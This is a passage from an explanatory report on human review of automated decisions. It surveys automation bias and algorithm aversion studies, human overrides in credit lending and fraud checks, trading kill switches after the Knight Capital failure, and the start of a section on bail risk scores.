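A system's past accuracy can make reviewers less careful. An officer whose software errs in one file out of 50 sees mostly correct results, and she may not learn of the errors that do occur. Each file without an apparent error gives her another reason to skip the next check. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical paper, notes that people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

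Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built this sort of trust in an experiment with 27 radiologists, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the share that very experienced readers rated correctly still fell from 82% to 46%.

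Workload matters partly because checking takes effort. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, summarised by Romeo and Conti, found that people over-rely on a machine even when they have only one task, and that they do so more when its output is harder to verify. A loan officer can compare two dates of birth in seconds, but she would have to redo the calculation to verify a credit score built from hundreds of variables. Even then, she would not know whether the forecast was good.

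Time pressure affects people differently before and after they see an AI's answer. Cao and colleagues (2023) varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the answer and how long they had afterwards. People stuck more closely to the AI's answer when they had less time afterwards, and trusted their own judgment more when they had more time beforehand. On spatial reasoning problems, people resisted the AI's suggestions even when short of time. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

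Reviewers can also hand responsibility to the machine. Skitka asked the students in the simulator whether the aid had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to make more errors of both kinds (correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). The correlations don't show which came first, since students who had stopped looking at the gauges might afterwards have described watching them as the aid's job.

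Uber required two employees to agree before it closed an account, which assumes that the second person will catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested a version of this assumption with 144 more students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. On average, students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. However, the co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, and both students saw the same screen at the same time. Two reviewers who judge a file separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better.

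It isn't clear that telling people they are responsible helps them catch machine errors. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI in hiring, cites an earlier flight simulation in which responsibility for accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. In a hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues (2023), stressing responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked the AI's recommendations.

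### Does better software make people careless?

If a good record makes people stop checking, improving the software could make the final decisions worse. Dell'Acqua modelled this possibility mathematically in a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, and then tested it on recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter receives a signal from the software about a candidate and uses it to estimate how likely the candidate is to be good. She can accept that estimate, or she can make an effort of size *C* to find out for certain. Because a correct decision is worth 1 to her, she makes the effort only if her chance of being wrong without it is greater than *C*.

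Suppose *C* is 0.1. If relying on weak software would leave her with a 20% chance of being wrong, she reads the CV properly and gets the decision right. If better software cuts that chance to 8%, reading the CV is no longer worth the effort, so she accepts the advice and her error rate rises from zero to 8%. Perfect software would bring it back to zero, so accuracy in the model first falls and then rises as the software improves. The recruiter is acting rationally because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she gives up, though her employer and the candidate may weigh the two differently.

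Dell'Acqua assumes for simplicity that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right, and says that the tension would remain in a more realistic model. This assumption is the weak point, and how much it matters depends on how accurate human checking is. If a recruiter who reads carefully is right only 72% of the time, accepting advice that is right 92% of the time may be her best decision.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform, at their normal rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applicants for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew who was good at maths. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a perfect one, and told them roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were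 for practice, mostly with the AI's help and with feedback after each decision. The table gives his estimates for the other 32.

| Recruiter's help | Accuracy of AI alone | Share of advice followed | Recruiter's accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

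Recruiters with the better AI were one percentage point less accurate than those with the weaker one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's other main measure, which also took account of how confident the recruiters were in each decision, those with the weaker AI did better by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. They also spent about ten seconds longer on each application, which is a much clearer difference.

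Still, the recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them work less. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the two groups also read different descriptions of their tools. One description said the tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other said it had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have changed behaviour as much as the accuracy did. Collins expects the result for time and effort to replicate, but not the one for accuracy.

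He also compares the recruiters with the software they were using. The better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. They rejected 26% of its advice, although only about 15% of it was wrong. An employer who chose the weaker AI to keep its recruiters alert would get 75% accuracy, compared with 85% from the better AI alone. The comparison only covers predicting a maths score from a form, so it leaves out whatever a recruiter might learn by calling the candidate.

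More experienced recruiters seemed to gain more from the weaker AI and less from the perfect one, because they were more willing to depart from the AI's recommendations. The subgroups were small, so this is at best weak evidence about the effect of expertise.

### People who reject good advice

The recruiters with the perfect AI showed algorithm aversion. Dell'Acqua had told them that its recommendations were right in more than 99% of cases, but they still wrongly rejected 15% of them.

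Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people earned money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, who was sometimes the participant. Some had first watched the model make forecasts and seen the results. They were less willing to choose the model than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The model was more accurate, but people saw it make mistakes, and they apparently forgave a human's larger mistakes more easily.

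Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Dietvorst's forecasters saw errors before they had to choose. First impressions may explain much of the difference between the two groups. Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied the order in which people saw a system's strengths and weaknesses. People who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors than people who saw the weaknesses first, but the second group underestimated what the system could do. Bank officers may therefore be more sceptical of new software if it happens to perform badly in its first week.

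People's stated opinions of a system are a poor guide to whether they will follow it. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it anyway.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underrates the software checks more often, and because checking always works, this distrust can only improve decisions. But real reviewers who distrust a good system also replace sound outputs with their own errors, as the recruiters in his study did.

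### More uptake, less accuracy

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that human involvement may help persuade staff to use a good tool, apart from any role in catching errors. The drawback would be the damage their modifications do.

Sele and Chugunova measured both effects in an experiment that they summarise in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could base their predictions on estimates from a statistical model or from other people. The researchers had picked human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

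When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, that share rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted the model's estimates less often than the nearly identical human estimates, which is consistent with automation bias.

The students were also less likely to adjust a badly wrong estimate than a slightly wrong one, and when they did adjust a bad one, they tended to change it by less. A safeguard against serious errors should do the opposite. A likely reason is that the students had no useful information that the model lacked. A profile that led the model to a bad estimate would probably have misled them too, making the largest errors hard for them to notice.

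By contrast, call workers at the child-welfare hotline described in the first section overrode the displayed score more often when a fault had made it badly wrong. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them. How much information a reviewer has that the system lacks may matter more than how hard she tries.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

People may also follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants decided whether to keep a teacher on, aided by a score predicting the teacher's performance. To test for automation bias, they told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the score when they were told it came from an algorithm.

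The second experiment also varied the teacher's name. Participants were more inclined to act on a low score if the name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch, and whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Romeo and Conti cite two other studies that found no automation bias and put the results down to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief.

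Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use a stricter definition of automation bias than Skitka did. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how people respond to a machine's advice and to the same advice from a person. Someone who defers equally to both shows no automation bias under the stricter definition, but deferring to a wrong score can still lead to a teacher losing her job.

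Selective adherence can cause discrimination even if the software is equally accurate for every group, because the reviewer corrects fewer of the software's errors for one group than for another.

The third experiment repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold for other officials, or even for the same officials once the scandal has faded.

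Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have made their software's choices fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) examined 58,765 vacancies that the company's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of CVs, and the recruiter could look at the list or ignore it before searching for candidates herself. She could not see the candidates' names, photos or gender.

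Kaya and Bogers measured the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, where 1.0 means parity. If the company had simply contacted the software's top recommendations, the ratio would have been 0.70. Recruiters who ignored the list reached 0.81, and those who looked at it before searching reached 0.85. Among the people recruiters contacted straight from the list, the ratio was 0.79, so the recruiters corrected only part of the software's imbalance.

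The gain from combining recruiters with the software is less certain than the gain from having a recruiter at all. Recruiters chose when to consult the software's list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked. The software's top recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted it (0.71), so the mix of jobs may account for some of the difference. The study also didn't measure whether the people contacted were suitable or got hired, so a recruiter could improve the ratio while choosing either better or worse candidates.

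### Who would be better alone

A 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. Sele and Chugunova's students and Dell'Acqua's recruiters both fit this pattern. The losses came from decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended towards gains, though far fewer experiments had tested these. Approving a loan or choosing whom to interview is a decision, so it belongs to the less promising group.

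Whether the reviewer or the software is better at the task probably matters because judging advice takes much the same knowledge as doing the task, as the experiment with bird photographs and hotel reviews suggested. This is a problem for legislators, because employers buy software mainly where it performs better than their staff, which is where a reviewer is least likely to improve on it.

The same team's 2026 analysis found a similar shortfall with generative AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that language models make automation bias worse, because fluent and assured prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts that doctors will make errors of both omission and commission when using them, but it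 bases that prediction on older kinds of software.

A language model changes what a reviewer has to check. A credit score is a single number that an officer accepts or rejects. A drafted refusal letter may contain a dozen claims, any of which could be false, and the model will not necessarily flag its errors, so reviewers would be more likely to miss them. But many of those claims, unlike a credit score, are easy to check against the file.

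Two experiments from 2025 tested doctors with other kinds of medical AI. Kim and colleagues found that the software's false alarms affected radiologists' diagnoses of brain aneurysms, although the most experienced radiologists remained the most accurate and consistent. In a study of skin diagnosis, Küper and colleagues found that more experienced participants relied more on themselves, and that trust in the system explained at most 24% of the variation in how much participants relied on it.

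### From students to trained staff

Reviewers are most likely to over-rely on a system when it has been right so far, its output is hard to verify, and they are busy or less expert than the system. They are also more likely to do so when its advice confirms what they already believe. They are most likely to under-rely on a system when they have seen it fail early on, or have a settled way of working that has served them well.

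Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge struck the best balance. A short training course might therefore move staff from avoiding AI to relying on it too much, which is a reason to test such courses before requiring them.

Many of these experiments used students or members of the public, but professionals make the same mistakes. Bond and colleagues (2018) asked 30 doctors to read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a computer's diagnosis alongside. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among doctors training as heart specialists and from 86% to 27% among the others. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter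 of cases. In 10% of cases, patients got drugs they did not need.

Experiments on students probably overstate how often trained staff would follow bad advice in their own field. Kücking and colleagues (2024) tested 210 nurses and physicians on wound assessment, and those with diagnostic expertise or specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with false recommendations. Expertise may not protect people who review outputs outside their speciality. An experienced loan officer knows a lot about borrowers, but perhaps little about why a model scored one of them badly.

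Experiments may also understate over-reliance, because researchers need enough errors to measure it. The computer was wrong in half of the single diagnoses that Bond's doctors saw, in 12 of the last 40 suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists, and on 12 of 100 events in Skitka's simulator. An officer whose software is wrong in 2 of 100 files gets far fewer reminders that it can be wrong. But unlike most participants, she can phone the applicant and ask about anything that looks odd.

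## Credit, trading and fraud checks

A lender's software gives each application a score, say from 0 to 100, that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The simplest policy is to approve everyone above a single cut-off, such as 60, and refuse everyone below it. A lender can also use two cut-offs, for example by automatically approving applicants above 70, automatically refusing those below 50, and referring those in between to an officer.

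The score is least informative in the middle band, because an applicant who scores 59 is almost as good a risk as one who scores 61. Suppose that at the bank with 1,000 applicants and 100 wrong outputs, the middle band contains 150 applicants and 45 of the errors that a single cut-off would make. The error rate in the band is then 30%, so an officer helps if the share of errors she corrects is more than 2.3 times the share of right outputs she spoils. The officer who corrects 40% and spoils 5% did more harm than good when she read every file, but in the middle band she fixes 18 errors and spoils about five right outputs, in 25 hours instead of 167. She may do worse than that, since borderline files are hard for people too. She also does not see the 55 errors outside the band.

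She can override the score in either direction. She might lend to someone just below the cut-off who has explained a missed payment, or refuse someone above it whose payslip looks wrong. The bank finds out whether the first applicant repays but never learns whether the second would have, a problem known as selective labels.

### A person in Europe, reasons in America

Under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), refused credit applicants in the EU will be able to request human intervention. According to the text reproduced by Lawplayer, they can express their views, have the decision reviewed, and ask for a clear explanation that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing. The EU gave national governments until 20 November 2025 to adopt the necessary laws, which they must apply from 20 November 2026.

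This right is harder to avoid than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, because it isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves automated processing", so a lender that adds a token human signature still owes the applicant a review.

The directive doesn't cover loans secured by a mortgage, however, so the right doesn't apply to the largest loan most people ever take. Under the directive, a lender that assessed a borrower wrongly can't later cancel her loan or change it to her disadvantage, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. An officer therefore has to catch a mistaken approval before the bank signs, but the bank can still correct a mistaken refusal afterwards if the applicant asks.

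The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Neither requires a human to make or review the decision.

Giving reasons for a refusal may be enough when the lender has a fact wrong. An applicant who learns that the bank refused her over an unpaid debt can see that the debt belongs to someone else with her name and dispute the entry with the credit bureau. Reasons help less when every entry is correct but the forecast is still wrong, because nobody at the lender has to listen to what makes her case unusual. A European applicant can explain that to an employee. Several lenders have let researchers study whether the employee then decides better than the software did.

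### Letting lenders move the credit limit

The closest thing to a direct test is *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019). The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company that sells credit scores to firms that supply goods to other businesses on credit. These suppliers are in effect lenders, averaging more than 7,000 borrowers each. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether a borrower will pay on time and recommends a credit limit. Many suppliers restricted how far their staff could depart from its recommendations.

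On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave about half of 428 lenders, chosen at random, a slider on the screen that showed the recommended limit. They could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had private information about the borrower. The other lenders saw no change, and none of them knew about the experiment. Together they lent to almost 500,000 businesses.

Credit2B didn't save the slider's position, so the researchers inferred its use from the gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent. The gap grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Their total lending did not change. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. They also moved credit away from the safest borrowers towards some with lower scores.

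To test whether these choices were good, the researchers fixed each borrower's share of a lender's portfolio at its December 2018 level and followed payments for two months. If a lender had shifted credit towards borrowers who then paid well, its weighted average would improve. Lenders with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in defaults than those without it, and a larger fall in the probability of sending a debt to a collection agency. Their portfolios' credit scores from another company, Experian, also rose two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

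A "default" in this trial was a payment up to 30 days overdue, which is much milder than defaulting on a bank loan. But the setting had an advantage over bank lending, because the suppliers mostly changed how much credit a borrower got instead of refusing it, so the researchers could still see how borrowers with reduced limits paid.

Almost all the improvement came from privately owned borrowers with no social media accounts. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it when the borrower was a publicly traded company or a private firm on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Costello and her colleagues take this to mean that the model already uses public information that once gave well-connected lenders an edge. Lenders could still add information that only a supplier would hear. For example, one lender noted that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the lender had offered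 generous terms from the start.

Discretion made payment worse among borrowers whom many suppliers competed to serve. But orders grew 68% more for lenders with the slider. The researchers couldn't link the orders to particular borrowers, but the lenders may have knowingly accepted slower payment to win business. An auditor who counted only late payments would record those overrides as mistakes.

The trial has some weaknesses. It lasted only two months, the researchers didn't register in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. No group lent exactly as the model recommended, so the experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average.

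The slider was also optional, so a lender who knew nothing special about a borrower could leave it alone. A law that requires an officer to decide every file forces her to form a view even when she has nothing to add. The results from Credit2B provide little evidence about how that would turn out.

### When the machine does better

By contrast, *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, found that an algorithm outperformed human underwriters in a randomised experiment at a large American car-loan company. The sample was two million applications across 40 states, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Both figures are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 loans approved by people had defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 approved by the algorithm would have.

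People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people did much worse, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to officers. The middle band is a good place to look for errors, but officers may be least able to correct them there.

Jansen and his colleagues give two explanations for the algorithm's lead. One is that people have a limited capacity to analyse complex problems. The other is agency conflict, which arises when an employee's interests differ from her employer's. For example, an officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans she makes gains from helping a borderline applicant qualify. The algorithm's lead was larger at thresholds where such conflicts were likely. The researchers' slides cite earlier work on loan officers'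 incentives to manipulate application figures to get loans approved.

The two trials tested different things. Credit2B's lenders adjusted the model's recommendations, whereas the car-loan company compared its algorithm with its existing human process. The people also had different information. A supplier deals with the same customers month after month, while a car-loan underwriter probably works mainly from the file, which the algorithm can read as well as she can.

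### What officers know and what they want

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang makes loans of several hundred thousand yuan to small businesses. According to the slides for a study of the company, its officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made them after seeing the AI's recommendation.

That study, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), measured how much profit the officers added beyond the AI's recommendations. They added more when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a form. They added less where agency problems were greater, meaning that their own interests conflicted more with their employer's. These results agree with both of the American trials.

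*AI-assisted Lending*, a discussion of the study, lists the kinds of soft information that officers wrote in their comments, including a firm's prospects, support from the owner's family, referrals, and explanations for a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem. A lawsuit lowers a score whatever its cause, but an officer who asks about it may learn that the borrower was suing a customer for an unpaid bill, which is a different risk from being sued by a supplier.

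Someone has to collect this information. Liu studied more than 30,000 loans made between 2011 and 2015 by another Chinese small-business lender, whose officers gathered soft information by telephone. Staff who have only thirty seconds for each file can't do this, however experienced they are. Even when officers have time, the evidence on their discretion is mixed. Costello and her colleagues cite one study in which officers' discretion helped to predict defaults and another in which loans approved through discretion performed no differently from the rest.

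Encouraging officers to question the software may also help. Tian Lu ran a field experiment on loan evaluations, published as *The Power of Disagreement*. Officers decided more accurately and fairly when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically rather than accept them automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Critical evaluation can work better than mere suspicion if it makes an officer look for evidence she would otherwise have missed.

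Lu's result on fairness is encouraging, but officers can also bring back biases that automation had reduced. Jansen and his colleagues cite three studies from 2019 and 2020 in their slides as evidence that automated lending speeds up mortgage processing and reduces discrimination. If the studies are right, a lender that reintroduces human judgment needs to check how the gap between groups changes, as well as its default rate.

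### Bankers overseeing a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system or override a fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. These tasks showed the researchers who was a productive worker and who was a reliable borrower.

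They used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" one considered only age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" one also considered gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third got advice from the fair AI, a third got advice from the generic AI and a third got none. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

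The warning made no visible difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but participants with an AI earned no more than those without one.

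Participants ignored much of the AI's advice, but it still changed whom they chose. Those without an AI favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI eliminated the gender gap but did not reduce the nationality bias. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals therefore failed as a safeguard, and a low rate of agreement with a biased system doesn't mean that human reviewers have removed its bias.

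The researchers had recorded participants' own preferences beforehand, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced choices about as strongly with an AI as without one. That is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that people might use even a fair AI's advice to discriminate more precisely.

Human judgment could add little in the experiment, because participants saw the same few facts as the AI and couldn't ask the applicants anything. The 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

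They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In the banking task, the generic AI was right about 92% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair AI, although the researchers had no separate test data and warn that such figures may be too high. A bank that cared only about repayment would therefore have chosen the discriminatory generic AI, and its staff would probably have gone along with it. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own account of the experiment, recommends continuously monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

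### Orders that nobody has time to approve

A trading firm's software can send more orders in a second than a person could read in an hour. Regulators therefore have people decide in advance what the software may do, and they want someone to be able to stop it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. A person designated by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm before the firm uses it. The firm must also set limits on the price, value and number of orders, the positions the algorithm can build up, and the number of instruments and trading venues it can use. If the limit is €1 million an order, a working control blocks a faulty €50 million order without a human decision.

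The regulation also requires "kill functionality", which means a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, at any or all of the venues it trades on. The function cannot cancel trades that have already gone through. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Its compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, said that in practice the rule does not require firms to build a single button that cancels everything.

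A firm is exempt from the testing requirements if its algorithm only makes investment decisions and people place the resulting orders by non-automated means. The Commission presumably reasoned that a trader would notice an absurd order. But the firm is still exempt if the trader enters every recommendation without reading it, which adds no check. Article 22 of the GDPR gives lenders a similar incentive to involve a person only nominally.

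The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop orders exceeding pre-set credit and capital thresholds, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders of an unreasonable price or size. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares.

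### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failed software update. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The function was also defective, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and signaled the function to stop.

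When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began filling customer orders and kept trading after they were complete. Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to prevent this. A second technician could have checked the installation, but no procedure required it. Between about 8 a.m. and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After trading opened, senior employees saw a large position building up on their monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them, and its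 figures lagged when trading was heavy.

The technicians then made the problem worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They were diagnosing the fault while the system kept trading, and they had no written procedure for such an incident. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A firm that is able to cancel everything may still hesitate, because stopping the system also interrupts its customers' genuine orders.

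The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked the account to any control that could block orders. If the positions had built up at a steady pace, the account would have passed that limit in about a second, which is too fast for a person watching a screen to respond but not for an automatic block. Human judgment could have helped weeks earlier, when Knight was choosing its limits and what would happen if the software exceeded them.

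Choosing limits well is hard, too. Knight had a control that rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the opening, and all 212 orders that caused the loss arrived then.

In March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed statements of their own, Knight's chief executive also signed the annual certification that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls actually complied. The SEC found that this wording was accidental and that the chief executive hadn't noticed it. In its internal reviews, Knight had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software itself failed. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

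### Alerts that are mostly false

A bank can hold a suspicious payment while someone looks into it, so its reviewers have far more time than Knight's staff had. The reviewers' problem is instead that most of the payments they look at are innocent.

Fraud is rare, so even good software produces mainly false alarms. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 900 frauds and 9,990 genuine payments, so only about 8% of the alerts are real. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each takes about 900 hours, and the reviewers never see the 100 frauds that the software missed.

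The accuracy test is misleading here. The system is wrong about 92% of the payments it flags, so almost anything a reviewer does reduces the number of errors. If she releases every flagged payment without looking, errors fall from 9,990 to 900 and 92% of her decisions are correct, but the bank stops no fraud. Fraud review therefore needs the weights described in the first section, since releasing a fraudulent payment usually does more harm than delaying a legitimate one.

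A reviewer who has just closed 20 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next alert to be false. She will tend to look less carefully and need stronger evidence before confirming fraud. People who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage scans, miss a larger share of them than people who search for common ones. Pressure to clear the queue makes this worse.

The bank could raise the software's threshold so that it flags only 0.3% of genuine payments. If it still caught 75% of frauds, about one alert in five would be real, and reviewers would have roughly a third as many alerts to read. They might well catch a larger share of the frauds they saw, but 150 more frauds would go through without anyone looking at them. The Commission's trading regulation requires firms to calibrate their market-abuse alerts to minimise both false positives and false negatives. With any given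 software, a firm can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

Customers bear the cost of false alarms. If the average fraud is €1,000, stopping 900 of them saves €900,000, but the check also delays payments for 9,990 honest customers. If each delay costs the customer €20 in time and trouble, the total is about €200,000 and the check is worthwhile. Above about €90 each, the delays cost more than the fraud. Most delays will cost far less than that, but a few will cost a great deal. Someone whose whole account is blocked may miss her rent or be unable to buy food. A bank that has to refund fraud but doesn't have to compensate for delays has a financial reason to hold too many payments.

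For many suspected frauds, the customer is the best source of evidence. A text message asking whether she made a payment can settle the matter in a minute. This does not work if a fraudster has tricked her into making the payment herself, because she will confirm it.

Suspected money laundering is harder to review, because the law in many countries forbids bank staff to tell a customer that they have reported her. A woman who has paid in €9,000 in cash from selling her car may find her account blocked without learning what she needs to explain. The reviewer can't discuss the suspicion with her, although talking to customers is what makes loan officers useful. The reviewer also gets little feedback on her judgment. Victims complain when a bank misses fraud, but nobody complains about missed laundering, and the bank may never hear what investigators made of its reports. If a bank can be fined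 for missing laundering but rarely has to pay for wrongly blocking an account, a cautious reviewer will keep the account blocked. A deadline for the review would limit the harm to the customer, but the bank would then have to release some money before anyone had finished checking it.

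## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

A judge setting bail has to predict whether a defendant will appear for trial and avoid committing a crime before then. Many American courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates these likelihoods from the records of earlier defendants. Some courts also use scores at sentencing to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The judge may reject the score in both cases, so these courts show how trained professionals use a machine's forecast when the decision remains theirs.

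### From a case file to a recommendation

Most risk scores use only a few facts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, lists age, criminal history, pending charges and employment among the usual ones. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American tools for bail, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and then rounded them to make scoring easier. COMPAS, which some states use at sentencing, draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its owner, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats the weights as a trade secret.

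The scores predict events that courts and police record, such as a missed hearing, a new arrest or a new conviction. A missed hearing is fairly easy to record accurately. An arrest is a poorer measure of crime, because many crimes never lead to one and arrest numbers depend partly on how heavily police patrol an area.

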